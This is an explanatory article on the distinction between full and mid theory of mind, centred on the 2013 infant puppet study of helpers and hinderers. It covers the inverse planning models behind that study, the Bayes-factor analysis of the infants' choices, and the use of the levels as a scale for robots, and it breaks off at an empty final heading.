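# Full and mid theory of mind, and their use as a scale for artificial agents

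## What the two levels are and where the names come from

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as goals, knowledge and beliefs to others and to use them to predict or judge behaviour. Full and mid theory of mind are two levels of that capacity, applied to scenes in which an observer watches one agent help or hinder another. An observer at the mid level thinks the helper wants the other agent to get whatever that agent wants, and assumes the helper knows what that is. An observer at the full level also tracks what the helper knows or believes about the other agent's goal, since the helper may be unaware of it or mistaken about it. The distinction comes from a 2013 study of ten-month-old infants. Researchers who build learning systems with robots in mind named the levels about a decade later and suggested that they might serve as a scale for artificial agents.

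An example shows what the terms mean. Maria is carrying a heavy box down an office corridor that ends in two closed doors, one to the archive and one to the storeroom. Her colleague Paul opens the archive door, and she walks through and puts the box down. Whether Paul helped her in a way that deserves thanks depends on things that nobody in the corridor can see.

Maria's goal, the state of affairs she is acting to bring about, is for the box to be in the archive. This is a first-order goal, meaning a goal about the world. Paul may also have a first-order goal, such as getting a file from the archive. But if he is helping Maria, he wants her to get where she is going, wherever that is. If she had been heading for the storeroom, the same goal would have led him to the other door. A goal that depends on another agent's goal in this way is a second-order goal. Hindering also involves a second-order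 goal, because the hinderer wants whatever the other agent does not want.

Paul knows where Maria is going if he has watched her carry boxes into the archive all morning. If he has just stepped out of the lift, he doesn't know, and he picked the right door by luck. If somebody has wrongly told him that Maria is filling the storeroom, he has a false belief, so he opens the storeroom door and gets in her way despite meaning well. In the relevant experiments, an agent has or lacks knowledge, usually because it did or did not see some event, while a belief is a representation that can be wrong.

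Psychologists test the two separately. A knowledge-ignorance test varies only whether an agent saw the relevant fact. In a false-belief test, the agent believes something untrue, and the observer must predict or judge its action based on that belief. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) retells the classic version: Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will search when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child must set aside where the marble really is.

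The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions make it look. Rakoczy's encyclopedia entry *Theory of mind* describes the core of the capacity as explaining behaviour by a desire and a belief together (a man bites into an onion because he wants an apple and thinks this is one), and calls "theory of mind" itself a "rather unfortunate term". The capacity doesn't require holding a theory in the scientist's sense. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) quotes a broad definition that covers any cognitive system, "whether theory-like or not", that explains behaviour by unobservable inner states. Researchers also disagree about which inner states to include. Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots*, collected five different inventories. One has intentions, desires and beliefs, another has desires, beliefs and percepts, and a third includes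 bodily feelings and emotional states. Only goals, knowledge and beliefs matter for the two levels.

### Four ways to judge a helper

In an experiment that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom published in 2007, babies of six and ten months watched a climber try and fail to get up a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When the babies could choose between the two characters, they tended to choose the one that had helped. Quite different processes could produce this preference, and some of them involve no theory of mind. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues set out the candidates, from the least to the most demanding, in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (2013).

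On the lowest rung, the infant responds to surface cues. Perhaps babies like things that push upwards, open boxes, or let a movement continue in its original direction. The earlier experiments controlled for this by directing the same movements at an inanimate object, and the infants showed no preference. This is decent evidence against the cue account, but Hamlin and colleagues concede that the cues might work only when the scene contains something that looks like an agent.

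The next most demanding account is the goal-completion account, in which the infant does attribute a mental state, but only to the agent in need. The climber wants to be at the top, so the infant judges whoever gets it there as good and whoever stops it as bad, regardless of what the helper intended. If the point of evaluating others is to find out who is likely to be useful later, keeping track of who brings about whose goals may be enough. The account also explains the control result, since an inanimate object has no goal for anyone to complete.

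The next account adds the second-order goal. The infant thinks the helper is trying to bring about what the climber wants, and the hinderer is trying to prevent it. But the infant does not consider whether either of them knows what the climber wants. The infant has seen the climber struggle uphill and assumes that everyone else has the same information. This level was later named mid theory of mind.

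On the full account, the highest level, the infant also represents what the helper knows or believes about the climber's goal, and can represent that knowledge as missing or that belief as mistaken. This is what Hamlin and colleagues mean by a second-order belief.

To distinguish between the accounts, they needed a scene in which a helper does the right thing without knowing that it is right, so they staged a puppet show. A lion repeatedly picks one of two toys, such as a flower over a duck. Doors then block the way to both toys, and two elephants take turns, one lifting the door in front of the flower and the other lifting the duck's. In one version, the elephants were onstage while the lion was choosing. In another, they were offstage, so the elephant who lifts the flower door is in the same position as Paul when he has just stepped out of the lift.

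An observer who relies on surface cues has little basis for judging between the ignorant elephants, since both make the same lifting movement. At most, the observer might favour the one who lets the lion repeat its earlier action. On the goal-completion account, the observer favours the elephant who opens the flower door because the lion wanted the flower and got it. An observer at the mid level also favours this elephant, but through more steps. The observer knows that the lion wants the flower, assumes that the elephant knows it too, and concludes that the elephant is trying to give the lion what it wants. The elephant loses this credit only on the full account. It never saw the lion choose, so it could not have been aiming for the lion's preferred toy, and its choice of door is no evidence that it wanted to help. For the same reason, the elephant who opened the duck door is not a hinderer.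 The observer may still think both elephants friendly for opening a door, but has no reason to prefer either.

The table lists the verdicts. It also includes a misinformed helper, who wants to help but opens the wrong door because of a false belief about the other's goal.

| Account | What the observer attributes | Informed, opens the right door | Ignorant, opens the right door | Misinformed, opens the wrong door |
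|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | No mental states | Depends on the movement | Depends on the movement | Depends on the movement |
| Goal completion | The needy agent's goal | Good | Good | Bad |
| Mid theory of mind | That goal, and the helper's second-order goal | Helper | Helper | Hinderer |
| Full theory of mind | Both goals, and the helper's second-order belief | Helper | No verdict | Helper who failed |

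In the table, the goal-completion and mid accounts agree on the ignorant helper, so Hamlin and colleagues put them in a single class of models. An observer who praises the ignorant door-opener has therefore shown a lack of full theory of mind, but has not shown mid theory of mind, because it may be tracking only whether the lion got the flower. Telling the two accounts apart requires a different scene, such as one in which an elephant strains at the right door and cannot lift it. The mid account recognizes that the elephant was trying to help, while the goal-completion account gives the elephant no credit.

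In the last column, the definition of the full level covers false beliefs, but the 2013 experiment tested only knowledge and ignorance. Hamlin and colleagues left it to future studies to test helpers who wrongly think they are helping. The ten-month-olds' choices fitted the full account best, but they are evidence only of sensitivity to a helper's ignorance, a weaker ability than tracking false beliefs.

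### Where the labels come from

Bianco, Rigato and colleagues use the phrases "full ToM" and "mid ToM" in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) to introduce a learning system that predicts where a simulated agent is heading. They credit the distinction to the 2013 infant study by Hamlin and colleagues, but neither "full theory of mind" nor "mid theory of mind" appears in that paper. Hamlin and colleagues contrast a "Full Mental model", a computer model that infers the goals and beliefs behind actions, with "No-Second-Beliefs", a version they made by removing a component from the full model.

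The wording seems to have appeared late even in that line of work. In the doctoral thesis *Theory of mind across biological and artificial embodiment*, Bianco (2022) describes the infant study as comparing a theory-of-mind model with "both simpler mentalistic models and non-mentalistic models". In the corresponding passage of the 2024 paper, the alternatives are cue-based and goal-attribution accounts "instead of full ToM".

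The terms changed meaning between psychology and robotics. In 2013, "mid-level" loosely covered everything between surface cues and the full account, including goal completion. Bianco and colleagues use "mid" only for the version with second-order goals. They also call this version "low-level ToM", whereas in 2013 "low-level" described the surface cues, which involve no theory of mind. The robotics usage comes from an earlier paper, *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (Bianco and Ognibene, 2022), which sorted mental states into low-level ones, such as intentions and goals, and high-level ones, such as beliefs. That is a reasonable way to sort mental states, but it doesn't match the definition based on second-order goals. Maria's wish to reach the archive is a low-level state in the 2022 paper's sense, yet an observer can attribute it to her without attributing a second-order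 goal to anyone.

Terms similar to "full" are also used in other senses. *Minimal theory of mind*, a philosophical treatment, separates the ability to exploit facts about what others see or believe from the capacity to represent mental states as such, and uses "full-blown" theory of mind cognition for a grade beyond both. On that scheme, a thief who steals only when no eyes are in view has the first ability, even if she never represents anyone as seeing anything. None of the grades depends on what a helper knows about another's goal.

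### Two meanings of "second-order belief"

The most troublesome shift concerns the second-order belief itself. Bianco and colleagues gloss it as the realisation that one can "hold a false belief about someone else's belief". In the infant study it was a helper's knowledge of someone else's goal. With the nesting written out, the terms look like this:

- First-order goal: the lion wants the flower.
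- Second-order goal: the elephant wants the lion to get whatever the lion wants.
- Second-order belief, as in 2013: the elephant knows that the lion wants the flower.
- Belief about a belief, as in the 2024 gloss: the elephant thinks that the lion thinks that the flower is behind the left door.

The observer's own thinking adds one more layer to each. At the full level as described in 2013, the infant thinks the elephant knows (or does not know) that the lion wants the flower. Under the 2024 explanation, the infant would have to realise that the elephant can be wrong to think the lion believes the flower is behind the left door.

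Both sentences have the same number of layers, but they differ in the innermost state. A want is neither true nor false, so the observer only has to compare what the lion wants with what the elephant thinks the lion wants. A belief can be false, so the observer may have to keep track of three things separately: where the flower is, where the lion thinks it is, and where the elephant thinks the lion thinks it is.

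Most researchers mean this second thing by "second-order beliefs". Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, use a story about chocolate. John puts the chocolate in a drawer, and Mary moves it to a toy box without noticing that John is watching. Children are then asked where Mary thinks John will look. The right answer is the drawer, even though John knows the chocolate is no longer there. Arslan and colleagues report that children pass ordinary false-belief tests at around four, but tests like this one only between five and seven. This is some evidence that beliefs about beliefs are the harder demand, but it is indirect, since these tests use spoken stories and questions, while the ten-month-olds only had to reach for a puppet.

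Some AI research defines second-order beliefs broadly enough to cover both senses. In *ToMATO*, a test of language models, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) note that the term "often" means beliefs about beliefs, then extend it to what one person thinks another wants, intends, feels or knows. By this definition, the elephant has a second-order belief about a desire, and Mary has one about a belief. Other AI research still uses the narrower sense. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), which simulates a teacher and an artificial learner, a first-order learner models the teacher's belief about the rule, and a learner with "second-order theory of mind" also models what the teacher thinks the learner thinks.

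The 2024 gloss is probably loose wording, since Bianco and colleagues correctly describe the infant study a page or so later as depending on the helper's knowledge of the protagonist's preference. But anyone who took the gloss as a definition and built a test for machines from it would be using the chocolate story. A robot might fail that story and still notice that Paul had only just stepped out of the lift, and so give him no particular credit for picking the archive door. That robot would have correctly handled the case that separates the full level from the mid level in the 2013 sense.

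## How a computational model separates the levels

Hamlin and colleagues wrote the full account as a computer program, then altered the program to get the simpler accounts. The program takes as input which toy the lion grasped in the puppet show, whether the elephants were watching, and which door each elephant lifted. From this it computes how strongly each elephant tends to help, hinder, or do neither. The full and mid levels differ by a single line of code, which changes the verdict in only one version of the show.

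### Inverse planning

The program relies on inverse planning, which infers an agent's goals and beliefs by assuming that the agent plans rationally and reasoning back from its actions with Bayes' rule. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) explain the name by analogy with vision, which is sometimes called "inverse graphics" because computer graphics produces an image from a scene, while vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces an action from goals and beliefs, and an observer infers the goals and beliefs from the action. Because many combinations of goal and belief could have led to the same action, the observer also needs some prior expectations.

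The forward half of the method is P(A | G, B), the probability that an agent with goal G and beliefs B takes action A. If Maria wants her box in the archive and believes the archive is on the left, she will probably walk to the left. The method assumes only that agents are roughly rational. In the 2009 model, an agent usually takes the most efficient step towards its goal but occasionally takes a worse one, so a single inefficient step doesn't rule out a goal.

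Bayes' rule supplies the backward half:

P(G, B | A) ∝ P(A | G, B) × P(G, B)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely each combination of goal and belief seemed before the agent acted. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every combination, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose an observer is sure that Maria knows which door is which, but has no idea which one she wants. While she is still some way off, Maria veers towards the archive. Someone heading for the archive might do that nine times in ten, and someone heading for the storeroom three times in ten. The probability that she wants the archive is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. If the observer is also unsure whether Maria knows which door is which, she might instead want the storeroom and have the doors mixed up. The equation has goals and beliefs together on the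 left because what an action implies about one depends on the other.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) says that inverse planning remains a standard model of theory of mind, but points to a weakness in how researchers usually test it. The experimenter lists the possible actions and their costs in advance, whereas a person watching a stranger has to work out what else the stranger could have done. In the paper's version, a language model proposes and rates the alternatives, and a probabilistic model then does the inference. The problem hardly affects the puppet show, where the lion chooses between two toys and each elephant between two doors, but an observer in a real office corridor would have to work out the options first.

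### Goals that depend on other goals

A first-order goal fits into this scheme easily, as a state of the world such as "the lion has the flower". A helper's goal is harder to write down because it changes with whoever the helper is helping. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, had already found a way to do it, by defining one agent's reward in terms of another's:

helper's reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of the helper's own action)

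If ρ is positive, the agent gains when the other gains, so it helps, and if ρ is negative, it hinders. The size of ρ measures how much the agent cares about the other relative to its own effort. Any action counts as help if it raises the other agent's expected reward, including pushing someone along, shifting a boulder or standing aside.

Ullman and colleagues tested the inverse planning model against the judgments of 20 adults, who watched clips of a large and a small figure moving around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The adults judged whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping the small one or was hindering it. For comparison, the researchers built a second model from ten visual cues, mostly distances and changes in distance. Across all four goals, the two models did about equally well. Their predictions correlated with the adults' judgments at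 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But for helping versus hindering alone, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.44. Both models were partly tuned to the data. The cue model was tuned more and still did worse on this distinction, which is fairly good evidence that adults don't rely on such cues alone.

The inverse planning model also made some mistakes that people didn't. In one clip, the small figure is about to reach the flower when the large one nudges it a step closer and then moves off to the tree. People took the nudge as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small figure was nearly there and a rational helper would not have made the effort.

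The helper in this model always knows what the other agent wants. Ullman and colleagues also assumed that agents know how their environment works, which they describe as a simplification, and they told the adults that both figures knew the whole maze. This is therefore a mid-level model, because it has second-order goals but no helper in it can be ignorant of or mistaken about the goal it is serving. Hamlin and colleagues kept second-order goals but made the helper find out what the other agent wants.

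### What the observer learns about the lion

In the 2013 program, the lion has a lasting preference between a flower and a duck, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Each time the lion acts, the program draws a goal from this preference, so a lion with a preference of 0.9 for the flower goes for it about nine times in ten and for the duck the rest of the time. To plan, the program picks an action at random and keeps it if it achieves the goal, with a one-in-a-million allowance for actions that don't. When both toys are there, the chance that the lion grasps the flower is therefore almost exactly its preference for flowers.

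At first, the observer expects the lion to strongly prefer one toy but doesn't know which. The code gives equal weight to flower preferences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. (The appendix lists "flower 0.2, duck 0.8" twice, but the second must be meant as the reverse.) The lion then grasps the flower four times in a row. Since the program draws a new goal each time, the probability of four flower grasps is the flower preference raised to the fourth power.

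| Preference for the flower | Weight before | Probability of four flower grasps | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4096 | 0.384 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.6561 | 0.615 |

Averaging the four preferences by their new weights gives an expected preference of about 0.86. The expected preference starts at 0.5, reaches 0.75 after one grasp and 0.83 after two, and then rises more slowly. It can never pass 0.9, because the observer doesn't consider any stronger preference.

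In a third version of the show, the flower was the only toy on stage while the lion was grasping. The lion's movements were the same, but they aren't evidence of a preference, because a lion that loves ducks will also take a flower if there is nothing else. The grasps are equally probable under all four preferences, so the weights of the preferences don't change and the expected preference stays at 0.5.

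### What the observer learns about the elephants

The program assumes that the elephant infers what the lion wants exactly as the observer does. An elephant that watched the four grasps also arrives at 0.86. An elephant that was offstage has no evidence, so the program gives it 0.5. The observer is therefore reasoning about an agent that is itself making an inference, and the two can reach different conclusions about the lion because they have seen different things.

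An elephant that watched the lion and wants to help opens the flower door with probability 0.86. One that watched and wants to hinder aims for whatever the lion doesn't want, so it opens the flower door with probability 0.14. A neutral elephant, which picks a door for reasons of its own, does so with probability 0.5. An informed helper is thus about six times as likely to open the flower door as an informed hinderer. If the observer initially thought the three types equally likely, seeing the elephant open the flower door once raises the probability of "helper" from a third to 0.57 and cuts "hinderer" to 0.09.

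For an elephant that was offstage, the corresponding probabilities are all 0.5, because a helper who wants the lion to have its favourite toy has to guess which one that is, and so does a hinderer. When an action is equally likely under every hypothesis, Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. Similarly, Paul gets no particular credit for opening the archive door when he has just stepped out of the lift.

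These numbers are simplified because they treat each elephant as wholly a helper, a hinderer or neutral. In the full model, every elephant has some tendency towards each, the three tendencies add up to one, and the program draws from them afresh for every door. A mostly unhelpful elephant will sometimes help, so a few lifts are weaker evidence about its character. If every mixture of tendencies is equally likely at the start, a rough calculation gives an informed elephant that lifts the flower door three times an expected helping tendency of about 0.50 and a hindering tendency of about 0.19. For the elephant at the duck door, the two numbers are swapped.

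To predict what infants would do, Hamlin and colleagues took the first elephant's share of the total helpfulness as the proportion of infants who would reach for it. In the rough calculation that share is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.19), or 72%, and their full model gives about 75%. Inverse planning does not require this last step; they chose it because it seemed intuitive. Other ways of combining the tendencies gave between 65% and 80%, so the exact figure matters less than where the model departs from 50%.

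### From the full level to the mid level

One line in the program records whether the elephants could see the lion's grasps. It is true when they were onstage and false when they were offstage. To get a mid-level observer, Hamlin and colleagues made this line true in every condition and changed nothing else. The offstage elephant's estimate then rises from 0.5 to 0.86, and the observer judges the elephant as if it had watched the whole show.

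The altered program still calculates what the elephant would infer from the grasps, but the result always matches the observer's own inference. Hamlin and colleagues describe the mid level slightly differently in words, saying that the observer takes the elephant's knowledge for granted without representing it. Both processes would give the same verdicts, so the program models what a mid-level observer concludes but leaves open how an infant or a robot would reach that conclusion.

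A later model shows how much an observer can get wrong by taking knowledge for granted, though the beliefs in it are about the world, not anyone's goals. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed adults animations of a student looking for lunch. From his office he can see a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and wrongly thought a Mexican truck was behind the building. To reach this conclusion, the model has to track what the student can see at each step, how his beliefs change, and what he would do next given his beliefs and tastes.

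The researchers then built a cut-down version called TrueBelief, in which the student knows where every truck is, so it can barely explain the detour. Over 73 animations, the full model's predictions correlated at 0.78 with people's judgments of the student's beliefs. TrueBelief's correlation was about zero, as expected, because it cannot represent a belief that differs from the facts. Its correlation was also lower for judgments of what the student *wanted*, at 0.72 against the full model's 0.91. An observer who is wrong about what someone knows will misread that person's goals too. The mid-level observer makes the same error with the offstage elephant, seeing a wish to help in what may have been a guess.

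The first experiment analyzed only 16 adults, and a model using simple motion cues matched their belief judgments about as well as the full model did (0.77), though it matched their desire judgments less well. In a second experiment, 176 adults inferred where hidden food carts were from the path someone took. The full model reached 0.91, against 0.63 for TrueBelief, and the motion-cue model did no better than TrueBelief. Baker and colleagues did not test children, and they left beliefs about other people's beliefs to future research.

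### The predictions side by side

Hamlin and colleagues sorted their models into four classes by their predictions for the three versions of the show. The percentages below are the predicted proportions of infants who choose the elephant that opened the door to the toy the lion had been grasping.

| Class | Lion chose between two toys, elephants watched | Lion chose between two toys, elephants offstage | Lion had only one toy, elephants watched |
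|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full theory of mind | about 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 2. Mid theory of mind, or goal completion that takes preference into account | about 75% | about 75% | 50% |
| 3. Goal completion that treats any grasped toy as the goal, or a cue that favours repeated actions | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% |
| 4. Random choice, or a cue that is the same for both elephants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

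Class 3 includes a cruder kind of goal completion, in which the observer assumes that the lion wants whatever it grasped, even if there was nothing else to grasp. This observer is certain that the lion wants the flower, while the others are only 86% sure, so the prediction rises to about 80%. The surface-cue accounts have no percentages because they don't involve inverse planning. Hamlin and colleagues placed them in classes 3 and 4 according to whether they predict any preference.

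The full and mid levels differ only in the middle column. The version with a single toy helps rule out class 3, since an observer at either level should have no favourite there, but it doesn't show whether the observer keeps track of what the elephants know. In this design, only infants' responses to elephants that were offstage can distinguish the two levels.

### Two accounts with one set of predictions

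The mid account and a goal-completion account share the second row of the table, and their predictions match in all three versions. Hamlin and colleagues used the same altered program for both and did not write a separate one for an observer who ignores the elephant's goals.

This doesn't weaken the comparison the study was designed to make. If infants show no preference between the offstage elephants, that counts against both accounts. But a preference would fit both equally well. The same holds for any machine that takes the test, so the puppet show alone can't establish mid theory of mind.

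Researchers can model intention and effect separately. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg had adults watch a red figure trying to reach a star in time while a blue figure moved boxes into or out of its way. Their model uses inverse planning to infer whether blue meant to help. It then reruns the scene without blue many times, with some randomness, to estimate whether red would have done better or worse alone. The second calculation is more demanding than goal completion as Hamlin and colleagues define it, because it accounts for what would have happened anyway.

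Adults considered both whether blue meant to help and whether red needed the help. In two scenes, they judged blue about equally likely to be helping and thought it had made a similar effort, but they held blue less responsible for the success in the one scene where red could have reached the star alone. When blue meant to help and red failed anyway, they didn't hold blue very responsible for the failure.

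Scenes like these separate an agent's intention from the outcome, which always match in the puppet show when the elephant is informed. The lion can't get past either door without an elephant, the elephants never fail to lift a door, and the lion always takes the toy behind it. An informed elephant that means to give the lion its flower therefore always succeeds, and is judged favorably under both accounts. The accounts would differ on a hinderer whose plan goes wrong and leaves the lion with the flower, or on an elephant that strains at the door and fails.

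## The experiment with ten-month-olds

Hamlin and colleagues randomly assigned 90 full-term infants, aged between nine and a half and eleven months, to watch one of the three versions of the puppet show. Thirty infants saw each version.

Another 37 infants started the experiment but were left out of the results. Twenty-one became too fussy, eight never chose a puppet, and the experimenters made a procedural mistake with the other eight. These losses were more than a quarter of the babies, but they were similar across the three versions, at 14, 11 and 12. That makes it less likely that one version distorted the comparison by putting off a particular kind of baby. Hamlin and colleagues suspect that the set made the infants fussy, since it had a brightly coloured wall and a lion that popped up from behind it as if from nowhere.

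### What the infants saw

Each infant sat on a parent's lap facing a small stage. The wall at the back had two openings, with a purple flower in front of one and a yellow duck in front of the other. Two elephants sat to one side, one in a yellow T-shirt and one in a fuchsia T-shirt. The lion appeared behind each opening in turn, as if looking at the toys, then came through and grasped one of them. It did this four times, and the toys swapped places between grasps, so the lion had to change sides to get the same toy again. An infant could therefore tell that the lion was after the toy and not the left or right opening. Half the infants saw it grasp the flower and half the duck, but in this section "the flower" means whichever toy the lion grasped.

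Two white doors then blocked the openings. The lion jumped three times behind the wall, with only the top of its head showing, but failed to get over. The elephants were onstage for this scene in every version, so even those that had missed the grasps could see that the lion was stuck.

In the last six scenes, the elephants appeared one at a time, in alternation, and each lifted its own door three times. These scenes were the same in all three versions, so Hamlin and colleagues could attribute a difference in the infants' choices to what had happened before the doors appeared.

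### Which elephant they reached for

After the show, the parents turned their chairs away from the stage and closed their eyes. An experimenter who did not know which elephant had opened which door held up both puppets, waited until the infant had looked at each, and asked "Who do you like?" She then moved the puppets within reach, and the first one the infant looked at and touched counted as the choice. A second person, who knew neither the elephants' roles nor which version the infant had seen, rescored every choice and agreed each time.

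The puppeteer did know the version and could have unintentionally made one elephant more appealing. To check, another observer watched the door-lifting scenes for every infant and guessed which elephant the puppeteer wanted the baby to choose. When the elephants had watched the lion, she picked the helpful one no more often than chance, and her guesses did not match the infants' choices in any version. An obvious bias in the performance is therefore unlikely, although one adult's guesses cannot rule out a cue that only babies respond to.

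When the elephants had watched the lion choose, 24 of the 30 infants reached for the one that had opened the flower door. If infants chose at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 700 experiments. When the elephants had been offstage, 14 of 30 infants reached for the flower-door elephant, and 14 of 30 did so when the lion had had only one toy to grasp.

A result that is significant in one group and not in another does not by itself show that the groups differ. Hamlin and colleagues compared all three groups with a chi-square test and found a difference (p = 0.01). The relevant comparison for the two levels is between elephants that watched and elephants that were offstage. The same kind of test on those 60 infants gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the elephants' presence during the grasps did make a difference to the infants.

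The even split in the one-toy version is evidence against both a mere liking for repeated actions and the cruder kind of goal completion. Some researchers have also suggested that babies prefer helpers because helpers tend to imitate the agent in need. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, point out that this explanation does not fit the door-lifting experiment, where the elephants' movements looked nothing like the lion's.

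Hamlin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no neutral elephant, so infants may have liked the helper, disliked the hinderer, or both. Either reaction alone would be enough to produce the 24 choices, so the result doesn't show that infants recognize both a goal to help and a goal to hinder.

### How far the numbers favour the full level

Tests against chance do not compare the full and mid models with each other, so Hamlin and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. The two models make identical predictions for two of the three versions, so the 60 infants who saw those versions cancel out of the ratio. The Bayes factor therefore depends only on the 30 infants whose elephants had been offstage, 14 of whom chose the flower-door elephant.

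Under the full model, each of these infants was equally likely to choose either elephant, so any particular sequence of 30 choices has a probability of (1/2)³⁰. Under the mid model, each infant chose the flower-door elephant with a probability θ greater than 1/2, so a particular sequence with 14 such choices has a probability of θ¹⁴(1 − θ)¹⁶. The Bayes factor is the first probability divided by the second, so it depends on θ.

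Hamlin and colleagues first took θ from their computer model, which put it at about 75%, and got a Bayes factor of 187 to 1 in favour of the full level. This figure is sensitive to small changes in θ. A θ of exactly 75% would give 224 to 1, so the model's unrounded prediction must have been slightly lower. Other ways of combining the tendencies would put θ between 65% and 80%. The Bayes factor favours the full level throughout that range, but it varies from about 8 to about 3,200.

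They then made a second calculation that didn't depend on the model's exact percentage. The mid level implies that θ is above one half, so they gave every value between one half and one equal weight and averaged:

(1/2)³⁰ ÷ [2 ∫ θ¹⁴(1 − θ)¹⁶ dθ, from θ = 1/2 to θ = 1] ≈ 5.8

The factor of 2 turns the integral into an average, because the range is half a unit wide. If infants have no preference, there is a 13.5% chance that exactly 14 out of 30 will choose the flower-door elephant. If they have a preference of unknown strength, the chance is 2.3%. The result is therefore 5.8 times as likely if infants have no preference.

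A ratio of 5.8 to 1 is useful but not overwhelming evidence. Someone who had thought the two levels equally likely should now give the full level a probability of about 85%, and someone who had thought the mid level three times as likely should give the full level about 66%. One reason to start out sceptical of the full level is that children under four who answer questions in words tend to condemn a person who causes harm, even if that person believed the action would help (Woo and Spelke, 2022, *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*). It would be a little surprising if ten-month-olds did better, though reaching for a puppet is a much easier way to answer.

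The ratio also depends on a few babies. If 17 infants had chosen the flower-door elephant instead of 14, it would have been 2.3 to 1, and with 19 it would have slightly favoured the mid level. A 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 30 runs from about 28% to 66%, so a preference as strong as the model's 75% is unlikely, but a mild one is still plausible. Hamlin and colleagues write that the results "argue forcefully" against both mid-level accounts, but that wording fits the 187 better than the 5.8.

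On the other hand, the second calculation is arguably too generous to the mid level. The mid level predicts an equally strong preference whether or not the elephants watched, and 80% of infants showed this preference when the elephants did watch. But the calculation averages over θ separately for each group, which allows the mid level to predict a strong preference in one group and almost none in the other. If θ is unknown but must be the same in both groups, the Bayes factor rises to about 45.

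| What the mid level predicts when the elephants were offstage | Bayes factor for full over mid |
|---|---|
| 65% choose the flower-door elephant | about 8 |
| About 75%, from the computer model | 187 |
| 80% | about 3,200 |
| Anything from 50% to 100%, with equal weight | 5.8 |
| An unknown percentage, the same as when the elephants watched | about 45 |

The figure of 45 is probably the fairest of these if the two groups differed only in what the elephants knew. If something else about the offstage elephants could have weakened the infants' preference, 5.8 is safer. Even this figure does not account for the possibility that a mid-level infant would have had no preference.

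Hamlin and colleagues also ran a permutation test, shuffling the infants' choices among the three groups a million times. In 1.8% of the shuffles, the shuffled data fitted the full model better than the real data did. The real pattern would therefore be unlikely if the version of the show had made no difference. But the test doesn't compare the full level with the mid level.

### Other reasons for having no favourite

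The offstage elephants were less familiar to the infants, as well as less informed, than the others. Infants who saw the elephants throughout the grasps had four scenes to get used to them and connect them with the lion. Infants in the offstage version first saw the elephants when the doors appeared. They then had to work out who these characters were, keep two similar puppets apart, and remember which one had opened which door. An infant who assumed everyone was informed but lost track of the elephants would also have chosen at random.

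The looking times give this explanation little support. Hamlin and colleagues measured how long infants kept looking once the lion had grasped a toy. Looking times fell gradually from about 14 seconds to 9 over the four grasps, as infants lost interest, then rose to about 12 seconds when the doors appeared, so infants seem to have noticed the change. They looked at each elephant's three door-lifting scenes for about 22 seconds in total, with no significant difference between elephants or between versions. The first time the flower door opened, infants looked for 11.1 seconds on average if the elephants had watched and 7.4 seconds if they had been offstage, as one would expect if the newcomers were harder to follow. But this is one gap selected from many averages, so it is weak evidence. Equal looking times also don't show that infants remembered equally well who had done what.

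Hamlin's own laboratory later published *Social evaluation of intentional, truly accidental, and negligently accidental helpers and harmers* (Woo, Steckler and colleagues, 2017), which Hamlin co-wrote. It lists the door-lifting experiment among studies that rely on "null effects", meaning that infants failed to distinguish between characters. Woo, Steckler and colleagues write that such failures "could reflect many underlying causes", including an inability to make sense of accidents at all. They therefore had infants choose between a puppet that helped on purpose and one that helped by accident, so that an infant who considered what the puppets knew would prefer one of them. The infants preferred the one that had helped on purpose.

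Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues object instead that reaching for a puppet doesn't separate what infants understand from what they like. Infants might have no preference between the offstage elephants because they don't count an unwitting act as helping, or because they do but have no wish to associate with someone who helps unwittingly. The difference matters for studying what infants count as helping, but less for choosing between the two levels. Under both explanations, the infants noticed that the elephants didn't know what the lion wanted, which a mid-level observer would not notice.

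A simpler account of helping in the same review is a more serious challenge. Infants may see helping as a joint action, in which two agents pursue a shared goal. They would then not need to attribute a second-order goal to anyone, but they would need some sign that the agents were acting together, such as facing each other or being close together. The elephants that watched the grasps had spent more time with the lion, so infants may have found it easier to see them as its partners. This could explain why infants had a favourite only when the elephants had been present for the grasps, even if the infants didn't keep track of what anyone knew. The explanation is speculative, and the door-lifting scenes had the same signs of cooperation in every version, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

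In this show, the elephants were absent whenever they did not know what the lion did. A better comparison would keep the elephants onstage during the grasps but put a screen between them and the lion. They would be as familiar to the infants as the elephants that watched, and near the lion for as long, but would not know which toy it preferred. If infants still had no favourite, absence could not be the reason. If they went back to choosing the flower-door elephant, the original result would look like much weaker evidence for the full level.

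### Ignorance without false belief

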